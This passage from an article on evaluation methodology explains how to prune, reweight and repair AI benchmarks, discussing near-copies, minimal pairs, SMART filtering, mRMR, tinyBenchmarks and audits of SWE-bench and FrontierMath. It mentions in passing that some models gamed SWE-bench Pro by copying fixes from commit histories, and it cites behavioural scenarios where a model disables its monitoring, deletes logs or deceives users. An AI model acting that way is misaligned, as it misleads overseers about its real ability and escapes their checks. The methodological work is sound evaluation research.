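*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, notes that clustered errors are too small on average when there are few groups, and gives about 50 groups as the standard minimum. The example suite has 81, counting the near-copies as one group and every other scenario as its own. But the near-copies, which are effectively a single observation, account for 91% of the clustered variance, so even 18.9 is a rough figure.

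The correction also doesn't change the averages. A still scores 30% and B 20%, because the near-copies keep a fifth of the weight. If they should count for less, those averages are wrong, and widening the interval doesn't fix them.

### One copy, with how much weight?

If the designer deletes 19 of the 20 near-copies, 81 scenarios remain. Model A misbehaves in 11 of them and model B in 20. A's rate therefore falls from 30% to 13.6% and B's rises from 20% to 24.7%, which reverses the order of the models.

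The designer could also keep one copy and count it 20 times, which restores the original rates. In general, if the remaining copy has weight w and every other scenario has weight 1, A's rate is (w + 10)/(w + 80) and B's is 20/(w + 80).

| Weight of the remaining copy | A's rate | B's rate | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.6% | 24.7% | −11.1 points |
| 10 | 22.2% | 22.2% | 0 |
| 20 | 30% | 20% | +10 points |

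B looks better behaved than A only if the repeated situation matters more than ten ordinary ones. The right weight for that situation depends on where the copies came from. If the designer drew the 100 scenarios at random from records of real use and 20 of them are nearly identical, then the situation is common and a weight of 20 is right. If the designer noticed one interesting failure and asked a language model for 20 variations on it, the number 20 reflects only how the suite was written, and a weight near 1 is a better default. The weight should also depend on how much harm the misbehaviour would do.

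De Silva and colleagues faced this choice with the equipment types in their benchmark, where air handling units account for 58% of the questions. They kept the imbalance because these units are the most common equipment at most sites, but they also publish a score that balances rules and equipment types. Publishing both scores is sensible when the designer isn't sure where the copies came from.

Keeping one copy at weight 20 saves 19 runs and loses little precision if the copies are alike. With ρ = 0.9, a single copy has about 10% more variance than the average of all 20. But the result of one run then moves a model's rate by 20 points, so an evaluator should repeat that run, or keep two or three copies and divide the weight between them.

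The physical-AI audit shows how much these choices can matter. Two of its 12 benchmarks test pointing and one tests reasoning about space in video, so with equal weights, pointing counts twice as much. When Navasardyan and Davtyan replaced each of the two closest pairs of benchmarks with its average, 22 of the 51 models moved by at least three places. GPT-4o rose nine places and Claude Sonnet 4 rose eight, while MiMo-Embodied-7B fell nine and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 fell eight. These last two had benefited from a suite that measured some of their strengths twice. Navasardyan and Davtyan don't present the new ranking as the correct one, since merging pairs is also a choice. Some of the movement may also come from missing scores (48 of 612).

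A scenario's weight can also shrink gradually as it becomes more similar to others, which avoids having to set a cutoff for what counts as a copy. *Balance of Benchmarks* (Lin and Lin, 2026) does this for 148 benchmarks. It measures how similar their written descriptions are, adds up each benchmark's similarity to all the others and to itself, and uses one divided by that sum as the benchmark's weight. Twenty identical copies that resemble no other benchmark would each get a weight of 1/20 and together count as one.

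One test of the method added complete copies of some benchmarks and refitted the ranking. Models moved by an average of 1.95 places with equal weights and 0.63 places with the similarity weights. The similarity weights did not predict held-out rankings better than equal weights did, so the evidence supports using them to protect against duplicates, but not to measure ability more accurately.

The advantage could also reverse when models had scores on different benchmarks. If a model had a score on only one of five related benchmarks, the skill they measured received a fifth of its intended weight for that model. Calculating the weights separately for each model, using only the benchmarks it had scores on, removed the problem in tests. The same problem could occur within a benchmark if some runs crash or time out.

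### Paraphrases and minimal pairs

Two nearly identical texts can measure different things. When De Silva and colleagues rewrote their maintenance rules as ordinary prose, scores fell by 4.2 points on average. If every model lost the same amount, the paraphrases would be redundant for ranking the models but not for estimating how well they perform. If some lost much more than others, the paraphrases would matter for the ranking too.

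When a model answers two paraphrases of a scenario differently, the designer should first check how often its answers differ across repeated runs of the same text. If they differ just as often, the difference between the paraphrases is noise, and running one version several times would be as good as running both. If answers differ more often between the paraphrases, the wording has an effect, and removing one version leaves the suite unable to detect it.

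*Minimal pairs* are a harder case. The two scenarios in a pair differ in a single factor, so that an evaluator can measure its effect. In one variant of DiagnosticIQ, De Silva and colleagues inverted the condition in each question so that the original answer became wrong. The leading model still chose the original answer 63% of the time. Because the two versions share nearly all their words, a filter for similar text would tend to remove one of them. This would also remove the evidence that the model was matching a familiar pattern instead of reading the condition.

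Filters based on results can fail in the same way. If every model that answers the original correctly gets the inverted version wrong, and every model that gets the original wrong answers the inverted version correctly, each result predicts the other perfectly. Such a filter would treat the inverted version as redundant, even though it is the only evidence of the flaw. Predictability across models, like variance across models, is therefore a poor guide to which scenarios are needed for a contrast.

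An invented example shows how removing similar scenarios can make an effect harder to measure. An evaluator writes 30 scenarios, each in a calm and an urgent version. A model misbehaves in 3 of the calm versions, and in the urgent versions of those 3 scenarios and 6 others. Urgency therefore raises the misbehavior rate from 10% to 30%, a difference of 20 percentage points with a standard error of 7.4. A filter that deletes one version of each pair at random leaves about 15 calm and 15 urgent scenarios, none of them matched. The expected difference is still 20 points, but the standard error rises to about 14, so the effect can no longer be distinguished from chance. A filter that always keeps the first version it finds might leave 30 calm scenarios and no way to measure the effect. A designer can avoid both problems by keeping or removing each pair as a whole.

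In *MetaEval*, a paper at the 2026 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, Wang, Wu and colleagues object more generally to pruning by content. They argue that items which look redundant may still draw different responses from strong and weak models, so a content filter can discard items that separate models well and keep items that don't. They instead group items by how models respond to them. They estimate how well each item separates models that know the answer from models that don't, how attractive each wrong option is, and which skills the item requires, then cluster the items on these estimates and keep one from each cluster.

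Their objection is sound, but grouping by responses can treat different scenarios as repeats. A scenario about deleting logs and one about leaking a password may produce the same results in every model tested so far, yet a new model might delete the logs and not leak the password. For behavioural tests, it is safer to remove a scenario as a repeat only if its text closely resembles another's and their results agree more than the models' overall ability would explain.

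### SMART filtering

Gupta, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Model Evaluation using SMART Filtering of Benchmark Datasets*, remove similar questions together with two other types. They first delete exact duplicates and subsets that differ sharply in form from the rest. Then they apply three filters:

- A question is easy if seven leading open models all answer it correctly with more than 80% confidence. A random 10% of the easy questions stay in.
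- A question is contaminated (probably part of the models' training data) if all seven choose the right answer with the same confidence when they see only the answer options.
- Questions are similar if the distance between their *embeddings*, numerical representations of their meaning, is below a threshold. The filter groups similar questions and deletes a random half of each group.

| | ARC | MMLU | CommonsenseQA |
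|---|---|---|---|
| Questions before | 3,530 | 14,042 | 1,221 |
| Easy | 64.4% | 35.0% | 27.6% |
| Contaminated | 3.5% | 4.4% | 0% |
| Similar | 12.6% | 3.3% | 8.9% |
| Total removed | 68.9% | 43.0% | 34.3% |
| Questions after | 1,097 | 8,000 | 802 |

The rankings of 29 models barely changed, with a Kendall's τ of 0.951 for ARC, 0.978 for MMLU and 0.965 for CommonsenseQA, but their scores changed a lot. Qwen2-72B, for example, fell from 93.9% to 83.0% on ARC, as one would expect after removing questions that strong models answer correctly.

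Gupta and colleagues also compared accuracy with scores from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. After filtering, the correlation rose from 0.783 to 0.845 for ARC and from 0.764 to 0.776 for MMLU, but fell from 0.666 to 0.660 for CommonsenseQA. Only the change for ARC is sizeable. Because they applied all the filters together and most of the deleted questions were easy, these figures are weak evidence of the effect of removing similar questions.

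In a reading of 100 questions deleted as similar, 93 were judged to be similar, five borderline and two not similar. This confirms that the filter finds similar texts, but it doesn't test whether models respond to them in the same way.

Deleting half of each group is also a compromise between keeping the group's full weight and reducing it to that of one scenario. It reduces a pair to one scenario but leaves ten of the 20 near-copies in the example suite. A and B would then tie, each misbehaving in 20 of 90 scenarios. Gupta and colleagues halve the groups to preserve the distribution of the dataset, which makes sense if large groups reflect common topics. If they reflect how someone wrote the suite, half of the excess remains.

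### Minimum redundancy, maximum relevance

SMART filtering deletes questions from an existing benchmark. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) instead builds a subset from scratch, using a machine learning method called *minimum redundancy maximum relevance* (mRMR). This method weighs what each question would add to the subset against how much it repeats the questions already chosen.

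The method uses *mutual information*, written I(X, Y), which measures how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. It is zero if the two are unrelated. A question's *relevance* is the mutual information between its results and the models' scores on the full benchmark. Its *redundancy* is its average mutual information with the questions already chosen. The procedure starts with the most relevant question and then repeatedly adds the one with the best balance of the two, measured either as a difference or as a quotient:

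difference = relevance − redundancy

quotient = relevance / redundancy

The difference and the quotient can rank candidates differently. Suppose one candidate has a relevance of 0.40 and a redundancy of 0.20, and another has 0.10 and 0.02. The first has the larger difference (0.20 against 0.08), but the second has the larger quotient (5 against 2). Bowyer and colleagues use the quotient because it led to better predictions of the full score in their tests.

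Relevance keeps the method from choosing questions merely because they are unusual. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (Smola, 2026) gives an example of what can happen otherwise, with three near-duplicate chemistry tests and an outlier that correlates with nothing. A criterion based on maximum uncertainty picks one chemistry test and then the outlier, because the chemistry test predicts the outlier worst. But the outlier doesn't help predict any of the other tests. Smola therefore prefers criteria that score a benchmark by how well it predicts the rest.

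Those criteria suit a designer who wants to reproduce an overall score. In a behavioural suite, the outlier might be the only scenario that tests whether a model disables its own monitoring, and it may be worth keeping because the results of the other scenarios don't predict its result.

mRMR is also a method for compression and not for repair, in the sense that the survey by Ling and colleagues gives these words. It measures relevance against the full score, which already contains any excess weight from copies. In a larger version of the example suite, with dozens of models, it would probably choose one near-copy early and avoid the others. Bowyer and colleagues then fit a regression that predicts the full score from the chosen questions, and such a regression would tend to give that one copy much of the weight of all 20. This is what a designer wants if the original weights were right.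 If they were wrong, the smaller suite reproduces the error at a lower cost.

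## Removing scenarios that are broken

A defective scenario puts a wrong result in the response matrix, whereas quiet scenarios and near-copies give correct results that an evaluator may not need. The wrong result can be either a *wrong failure*, where the scoring rejects work that does what the task asked, or a *wrong pass*, where it accepts work that does not.

Removing broken scenarios should change a benchmark's score, so mistakes in the removal are hard to notice. An evaluator who is only shortening a benchmark can check the smaller set's score against the full set's, but here the full set's score may itself be wrong.

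### Defective or hard

If every model fails a scenario, its column in the response matrix is all zeros. The task may be too hard for all of them, or the scoring may reject every correct solution. The zeros look the same in both cases, so somebody has to read the task, the scoring code and some of the attempts.

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 coding tasks from open-source Python projects, includes tasks whose tests reject correct solutions. A model sees a description of a problem and the project's code, but not the tests that decide whether its change passes. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives the example of a task to make a diagram tool read type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description doesn't mention, so the import fails for many correct solutions. Another task describes one of three bugs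 that the original programmer fixed together, but its tests check all three.

Defects can also be mistaken for the limit of what models can do. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems maintained by the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* estimated that the models of the time could solve at most 70% of the problems, even with many runs pooled. It cited an estimate from the benchmark's release that 7% of the problems had errors. A review in 2026 found errors in 42%, so some problems that seemed out of reach may have had a wrong answer in the key.

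A pass doesn't prove that a scenario is sound either. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them require a parameter called `edit_only`, which isn't explicit in the task description. The model's reasoning included the parameter and roughly which version of the software had introduced it, so the model had probably learned this in training. If a designer kept the task because GPT-5.2 passed it, the benchmark would reward models for remembering details of the software.

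A zero is just as ambiguous in behavioural tests. The 40 quiet scenarios in the example suite count as good behaviour, but a model might also score zero because it never found the opportunity to misbehave or because the scorer missed its misbehaviour.

### Audits that look only at failures

Auditors tend to start with failures, since a task that strong models keep failing looks suspicious. But an audit of failures can find only undeserved failures, not undeserved passes. If a designer removes only the tasks this audit finds, scores rise even if undeserved passes were just as common.

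OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, published in February 2026, selected tasks in this way. It covered the 138 tasks, or 27.6% of the set, that the company's older model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported. OpenAI concluded that at least 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 tasks, had serious flaws. About 49 had tests that required particular implementation details, 26 had tests for functions that the description left out, and seven had other problems.

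At least 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%, are therefore flawed. The 59% figure can't be applied to the whole benchmark, because the auditors picked tasks with failures, and tests that reject correct work cause failures. Wrong failures are probably much rarer among the other 362 tasks, since o3 solved those consistently, but wrong passes would be concentrated there, and the auditors didn't check those tasks.

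OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark rather than deleting the 82 tasks. Deleting them could put two models that had each passed 400 of the 500 tasks, or 80%, more than seven points apart. If one model's 100 failures included all 82 flawed tasks, its new score would be 400 out of 418, or 95.7%, which is the largest possible increase. If the other model had passed 31 of the 82, it would lose those passes and score 369 out of 418, or 88.3%. Some of that gap might be deserved if the 31 passes came from memory.

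The same habit makes models look better in behavioural tests. To find false alarms, reviewers often read only the transcripts that a scorer has marked as misbehaviour. Suppose that six of A's ten marks in the varied scenarios are false alarms, and that the scorer missed real misbehaviour by A in six quiet scenarios. The errors cancel, so A's rate of 30 out of 100, or 30%, is correct. Removing only the six false alarms lowers it to 24 out of 94, or 25.5%. Removing all 12 wrongly scored scenarios still gives too low a rate, 24 out of 88, or 27.3%, because A misbehaved in half of them. To get the correct 30%, the evaluator has to correct the 12 results and keep the scenarios.

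### SWE-bench Pro and FrontierMath

In its February audit, OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but it withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after auditing that benchmark too. Reviewers chose tasks differently in these two audits and in Epoch AI's revision of FrontierMath.

| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the set | 500 | 731 | 350 |
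| Basis for choosing cases | o3 did not solve them consistently | An automated filter read instructions, attempts and tests | An AI-assisted review, followed by human review |
| Tasks judged defective | At least 82 of 138 reviewed | 200 or 249 of 286 reviewed | 147 |
| Share of the whole set | At least 16% | 27% or 34% | 42% |

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes two separate reviews of the 286 SWE-bench Pro tasks that a filter had flagged. In one, AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision, which gave 200 broken tasks. In the other, five engineers reviewed each task, which gave 249. The counts differ by 49 on the same tasks, so whether a task is broken is partly a matter of judgement. Nobody gave the other 445 tasks a deeper review, so both counts omit any broken tasks among them.

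This audit did look for wrong passes. One of its categories is tests with low coverage, which let an incomplete fix through. The agents put 4.1% of the benchmark in this category and the engineers put 9.4%, the largest difference between the two reviews. But the filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, so it may have been better at finding wrong failures than wrong passes.

The published scores also show that models can pass many broken tasks. The best models reached 80.3% on the 731 tasks, which leaves 144 failures. If 200 tasks are broken, a model with that score passed at least 56 of them. Deleting all 200 could therefore put its score anywhere from 73% to 100%, depending on how many of the 200 it passed.

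Some models may have passed by guessing what the tests required or by remembering the original fix. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that others cheated by copying solutions from the projects' commit histories, and that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro for this reason. An audit of failures would miss all of these cases because the models passed.

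One commenter quoted in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post, describes auditing the whole set and finding 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. That range may be lower than OpenAI's because it counts only tasks that reject correct solutions, not tasks with tests that are too lenient.

In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the benchmark's problems and that a human review would follow. The notice doesn't mention selecting problems for review by models' results, though it also doesn't explicitly state that reviewers checked every problem. In June, according to the changelog in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338.

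Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose for all models after the FrontierMath audit, while the rankings stayed similar. A thorough audit of FrontierMath should raise scores, because most errors in such a benchmark lower them. If the answer key is wrong, every correct answer is marked wrong, and a model will rarely give the same wrong answer as the key. The rise is therefore not a sign that the audit was one-sided. In coding benchmarks, errors can also raise scores, since incomplete code can easily pass a weak test, so rising scores are weaker evidence of a good audit there.

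The correction greatly affects absolute scores. If all 147 errors had made correct answers fail, no model could have scored above 58% on the old version without matching a wrong answer key. On the new version, Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the three easier tiers and 88% on the hardest. A chart that combined scores from the two versions would show progress that came partly from fixing the test.

### Quality filters that change the mix

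SWE-bench Verified was itself created by filtering out flawed tasks. In *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), OpenAI describes how 93 developers examined 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench, with three developers per task. One developer's serious objection was enough to discard a task, and 68.3% were discarded. The developers answered set questions about vague descriptions and tests that reject valid solutions, but they could report tests that were too easy to pass only in a free comment field. The filter therefore mainly targeted tasks that would wrongly fail a model, and it still let at least 82 flawed tasks through.

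GPT-4o's score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the 500 tasks in the new one. If it would also have scored 16% on the 1,699 tasks from which those 500 were selected, it would have passed about 9% of the tasks left out, so at least some of them were passable. OpenAI acknowledges that the filter was probably too strict.

The filter also made the remaining tasks easier on average. Tasks that would take an engineer more than an hour fell from about 22% of the set to less than 10%, even though OpenAI kept as many of them as it could. To find out whether this explained the higher scores, OpenAI compared scores within each difficulty level. These would have stayed the same if the shift towards easier tasks were the only cause, but they rose, most clearly in the two easiest levels.

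This is good evidence that the filter didn't remove only hard tasks. But the difficulty levels are broad, so the kept tasks could still be easier than the removed ones within each level. The filter also removed tasks with vague descriptions. Such descriptions are common in real software work, where an engineer can ask a colleague what a bug report means. SWE-bench Verified therefore measures how well models handle clearly described problems.

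A filter can change the population even more when there is no answer key. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. Ten researchers scored model-written proposals from 1 to 5 and reported how confident they were. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues checked a researcher's preference against the scores of two others who had taken no part in that discussion.

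These held-out researchers agreed with 53% of the preferences recorded before discussion, barely above the 50% expected by chance. They agreed with 68% of the preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence after discussion. Baig and colleagues report lower agreement when only one of these conditions was met, with 59% for strong-confidence preferences before discussion and 49% for preferences of all confidence levels after it. The 68% figure is imprecise because it is based on only 65 of the 353 preferences recorded after discussion.

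To build the benchmark, the researchers also required a gap of at least two points between the two scores and let no proposal appear in more than ten comparisons. Without that limit, one proposal would have appeared in 40 of 166 comparisons. This left 92 comparisons, with an estimated agreement of 77%. They covered 50 of the 135 proposals the researchers had scored.

The 92 comparisons are cases in which a researcher felt sure and saw a large difference in quality. Many of the excluded cases were probably noise. According to the recorded discussions, 37% of disagreements came from misreading, confusing text, unclear prompts and ignorance of earlier work. But another 44% came from different expectations about how well a technique would work, or different views on how to weigh importance, tractability and novelty. These are real disagreements about research, and a filter on confidence and score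 gaps removes them along with the misreadings.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences in 60% of the comparisons. This shows that models do worse than researchers on fairly clear cases, but not how well they would judge contested proposals, where a research group may most want advice. A model that agrees with the researchers could also be wrong, since ten researchers from two organisations could share a mistaken preference.

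Baig and colleagues openly restrict the benchmark to cases where humans agree. This is reasonable, because if researchers agree with a label only 53% of the time, a model with excellent judgement would score about the same as one that guesses. The restriction is a problem only if someone treats the score as a measure of research judgement in general.

Behavioural tests face the same choice. If evaluators keep only the transcripts on which every reviewer agrees whether a model deceived its user, flagrant lies and plain honesty stay in, and misleading half-truths drop out. (A filter that keeps whatever divides the measured models can do the opposite and favour disputed labels.)

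### The cost of leaving errors in

Leaving known errors in a benchmark also biases the results. If a test rejects correct work, models that do the task properly lose a point, while a model that reproduces the original fix from its training data may still pass. OpenAI found evidence that models trained on a SWE-bench Verified problem were more likely to solve it, because they had information missing from the description. Keeping such tasks can therefore distort the models' ranking as well as their scores.

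Whether a one-sided removal helps depends on how many wrong passes it leaves behind. If the model with 400 passes solved all 82 flawed tasks correctly, its score under perfect grading would be (400 + 82 − W)/500, where W is the number of its passes that were wrong.

| Wrong passes | Score with perfect scoring | Score with all 500 tasks | Score without the 82 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.4% | 80% | 95.7% |
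| 40 | 88.4% | 80% | 95.7% |
| 80 | 80.4% | 80% | 95.7% |

With no wrong passes, removal fixes nearly all of the error. With 80 wrong passes, it turns an almost accurate score into one that is 15 points too high. Removal breaks even at about 43 wrong passes, so for a model that scores this high, one-sided removal helps if wrong failures outnumber wrong passes by about two to one.

Auditors can't estimate W from an audit of failures, but they can by checking a random sample of passes. If they check 50 and find none wrong, the 95% upper bound is about 6%, or 23 of the 400 passes. That is well below 43, so removing the 82 tasks would be better than keeping them.

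Correcting a defective scenario is usually better than deleting it, because a correction keeps the mix of tasks the same. Epoch AI corrected most of the faulty FrontierMath problems, but it removed seven of the 50 problems in the hardest tier and only five of the 300 in the other tiers.

Corrections can be one-sided too. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that Epoch fixed two problems in the hardest tier in January 2026. For one, only the grader was wrong, so Epoch could regrade models' existing answers. For the other, the problem statement was wrong and models had to try again, but Epoch reran only those that had scored above 10%. Weaker models had no chance to gain the roughly two percentage points that one problem is worth in a set of 48. They would probably have failed anyway, and Epoch disclosed the rule, so readers can allow for it.

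## How well pruned benchmarks reproduce the full result

When a designer drops scenarios to save money rather than to repair the benchmark, the score should stay the same. Researchers have a standard way to test whether it does. They take a response matrix for many models and split the models into a reference group and a held-out group. They use the reference models' full results to choose which scenarios to keep, and often also to work out how to estimate a full score from those scenarios. They then estimate each held-out model's full score from its results on the kept scenarios alone and compare the estimate with the real score.

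Studies of pruned benchmarks usually report the mean absolute error, which is the average size of the gap between estimated and real scores in percentage points, and the rank correlation between those scores. Testing a subset on models that weren't used to build it is essential, because it can look perfect on the models that were.

### Anchor points and tinyBenchmarks

Two methods from 2024 are still the usual points of comparison. *Anchor points*, by Vivek and colleagues, works in four steps, as Bowyer and colleagues describe it:

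1. Represent each question by its column in the response matrix, meaning the list of reference models' results on it.
2. Sort the columns into clusters, as many as the number of questions to keep.
3. Keep the most central question of each cluster.
4. Run a new model on these questions and average its results, weighting each by its cluster's share of the benchmark.

If A and B are the reference models for the example suite and never misbehave in the same varied scenario, the suite has only three different columns. In 50 scenarios neither model misbehaves, in 30 only A does, and in 20 only B does. Anchor points can therefore cut the suite to three scenarios with weights of 50%, 30% and 20%, which exactly reproduce the full suite's misbehavior rates of 30% for A and 20% for B.

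But the method can't predict what a new model will do. Model C misbehaves in 25 of the quiet scenarios and ten of the varied ones, so its full rate is 35%. No combination of the three weights gives 35%, because the estimate is at least 50% if C misbehaves in the scenario that represents the 50, and 0%, 20%, 30% or 50% if it doesn't.

*tinyBenchmarks*, by Maia Polo and colleagues, adds item response theory. It fits a model like the two-parameter one described earlier, clusters the questions by their fitted discrimination and difficulty, and keeps 100 of them. Each fit uses about 296 reference models, according to *MINCE* (Das, Patwari and colleagues, 2026).

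A new model's results on the 100 questions then lead to two estimates. One is the same weighted average as in anchor points. For the other, the method works out the new model's ability from its answers, calculates its chance of success on every question it did not attempt, and averages these chances with its real results. The final estimate blends the two:

estimate = λ × weighted average + (1 − λ) × model-based estimate

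λ = b² / (b² + v/(4n))

Here n is the number of kept questions, v is the variance of results across questions, and b is the typical error of the model-based estimate. With n = 100, v = 0.2 and b = 3 points (0.03), λ is 0.64, so most of the weight goes to the average. With b = 1 point, λ falls to 0.17. Because b comes from the reference models, λ doesn't change to compensate when the item response model fits a new model badly.

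### Results on models like the reference models

A later paper, *Rethinking LLM Evaluation* (Shaobo Wang and colleagues, 2026), introduced EssenceBench, which uses a genetic algorithm to search for subsets of questions that reproduce the full ranking. With 50 of the roughly 10,000 questions in HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, 95% of models shifted by no more than 5% of the leaderboard's length, which would be 20 places among 400 models. That is accurate enough to separate strong models from weak ones on a long leaderboard, but not to choose between models ranked close together.

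Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, compared 11 methods for estimating a model's full benchmark score from a subset of questions. They used 19 benchmarks, each with results from at least 84 models. They randomly chose three quarters of the models as reference models, estimated the score of each remaining model from 50 questions, and repeated this 100 times. The plain average on 50 random questions missed the full score by 4.8 points on average, and the blended estimate from tinyBenchmarks missed it by 3.3 points.

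A very simple method did better, with an average error of 2.9 points. It draws 50 questions at random and uses the reference models to fit a regression that predicts the full score from the 50 results. Repeating the draw 10,000 times and keeping the subset that predicted best lowered the error only to 2.7 points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that choosing questions carefully matters little, and that nearly all the benefit comes from learning how the subset relates to the full score.

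They also claim that plain random sampling beats every other method if it gets twice as many questions, but their own averages don't support this. The error with 100 random questions was 3.3 points, higher than with regression on 50. Plain random sampling with twice as many questions does match tinyBenchmarks, and it needs no reference models.

Bowyer and colleagues attribute more of the accuracy to selection. They combined mRMR, the method that balances relevance against redundancy, with a regression that also accounts for pairs of questions. With 30 reference models and 10% of the questions in seven benchmarks, this combination had an average error of 1.5 points. The best of 10,000 random subsets, with the same kind of regression, had an error of 1.9 points. Selection therefore seems to help, but less than regression does.

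Their method was also accurate on models from new developers. When they held out a whole family, such as all the Qwen models, the average error was still about 1.5 points.

### Results on stronger models

People who run benchmarks mostly want to know about new models, which are often better than the old ones. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran a second test with the weaker half of the models as reference models and the top 30% as held-out models. Bowyer and colleagues repeated this test in 2026. They used response data that Zhang and colleagues had prepared, so the two studies are not fully independent, but the methods and the number of questions differ. The table gives the mean absolute error in percentage points.

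| Method | Zhang: similar models | Zhang: stronger models | Bowyer: similar models | Bowyer: stronger models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of random questions | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Best of 10,000 random subsets, with regression | 2.7 | 12.8 | 1.9 | 10.5 |
| Anchor points | 4.9 | 5.6 | 3.8 | 9.0 |
| tinyBenchmarks, blended estimate | 3.3 | 4.7 | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| mRMR with regression on pairs | not tested | not tested | 1.5 | 10.5 |

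The methods that did best on similar models were the worst on stronger ones. Only one method, an estimator that corrects its own predictions with the sampled results, beat the plain average of a random sample in both studies. It lowered the error only from 4.6 to 4.0 points in the first and from 3.1 to 2.9 in the second.

Regression fails here for the same reason that it succeeds on similar models. In the simplest version, it predicts

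full score = reference average + V/(V + E) × (subset score − reference average)

where V is the variance of the reference models' full scores and E is the variance of the noise from using a small subset. Suppose the two are equal and the reference models average 40%. A model that scores 50% on the subset then gets a prediction of 45%, which is sensible, because a model from that pool with a score of 50% was probably a little lucky. But a much stronger model that scores 80% on both the subset and the full benchmark gets a prediction of 60%.

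In the first study, using 200 questions instead of 50 reduced the error of the plain random average from 4.6 to 2.0 points, but reduced the error of regression on a random subset only from 13.6 to 11.1. A larger subset would have fixed the regression if noise were the only problem. Another likely cause is that weak models fail questions that strong models pass. If every reference model failed a question, its column is all zeros, so the regression can't estimate how much passing it should count. It gives the question no weight, and a stronger model gets no credit for passing it.

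The rankings also became less accurate. Bowyer and colleagues measured Kendall's τ between estimated and real scores. For mRMR, it fell from 0.84 on similar models to 0.51 on stronger ones, so the share of model pairs in the right order dropped from about 92% to 76%. Most of this drop came from the method rather than from the top 30% of models being closer together and harder to rank, because τ for random subsets hardly changed, from 0.77 to 0.76. Rankings from a reduced suite are usually more reliable than scores, as Ndzomga found on agent benchmarks, but not if a regression trained on weaker models produces them.

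The results improved only a little when the reference models came from the bottom 70% instead of the bottom half. mRMR's error was then 7.6 points, still more than twice that of a random subset.

### How many questions or which ones

tinyBenchmarks was the most robust of the older methods in that test, but it can still miss badly. Das and colleagues ran it on MMLU with seven models of 3 to 35 billion parameters. Its error ranged from 0.1 to 17 points, with an average of 5.3. A random draw of 100 questions would miss by about 3.7 points on average at these accuracy levels, so tinyBenchmarks did no better than chance here. All seven models answered the same 100 questions, however, so this is closer to one unlucky result than to seven.

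Das and colleagues compare this with their own method, MINCE, which determines how many questions to keep rather than which ones. For each possible size, it draws 10,000 random subsets and records the largest error among the seven models on each. It then takes the 95th percentile of these errors and stops increasing the size when the next step would lower it by less than one point. For MMLU, this method keeps 1,500 of 14,042 questions. The average error was 0.44 points, one-twelfth of the error for tinyBenchmarks.

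That comparison favors MINCE, because MINCE used 15 times as many questions and was tested on the same models that had determined the subset's size. Its subset also had a lower error than average by chance. The average error over 100 random subsets of the same size was 0.85 points, which would make the advantage about sixfold. The expected sampling error for a random subset that large is about 0.9 points, so the experiment mainly confirms that 1,500 questions give a smaller error than 100.

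MINCE also had a large error on a compressed version of Phi-4-mini that runs on laptop chips. Its subset of IFEval, a test of instruction following, gave 54.2%, while the full score was 62.4%. The error was only 1.8 points for the uncompressed model, but even a new version of a familiar model can fail different questions.

Selecting questions for their information does not guarantee better results than selecting them at random either. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) used Fisher information to select between 50 and 1,000 questions from the 12-model data of Zhou and colleagues. At 1,000 questions, the usual calculation gave a Kendall's τ of 0.69 with the full ranking, compared with 0.89 for random questions. A version that allows for uncertainty about each question's difficulty reached 0.87, but neither version reliably beat random selection at any size.

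Mandujano Reyes attributes this to the full ranking used for comparison, which came from the same fitted statistical model that scored the subsets. That makes the ranking easy for any reasonable subset to reproduce. This explains why random questions did well, but not why the most informative ones did so much worse. Fisher information is usually calculated at a single reference ability. At the median model's ability, 44% of the questions had almost no information, and at the strongest model's ability, 88% did. A subset that suits one ability level may therefore be poor at ordering models at other levels.

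### A better random subset

Random subsets have a weakness of their own, the common shift that an unlucky draw gives to all models' scores. In *Random Is Almost Enough?*, Ling and colleagues propose BestRand, which tries to avoid such draws without predicting anything from past results. To keep k questions, it

1. draws a pool of 4k questions at random and runs five *probe models* on it;
2. draws 128 random subsets of k questions from the pool;
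3. keeps the subset on which the probe models' average scores are closest to their averages on the pool.

New models then run on that subset, and each model's plain average score is its estimate. If a subset is unusually easy for the probe models, it probably is for other models too, so rejecting it removes part of the common shift.

On 44 text benchmarks, using 10% of the questions, the method's average error was 2.7 points, compared with 3.2 for a single random draw, 3.3 for tinyBenchmarks and 6.8 for anchor points. On ten agent benchmarks, its average error was 4.8 points, compared with 5.5 for a random draw. The main benefit is fewer large errors. Ling and colleagues report that the risk of a large error is about half that of three strong alternatives.

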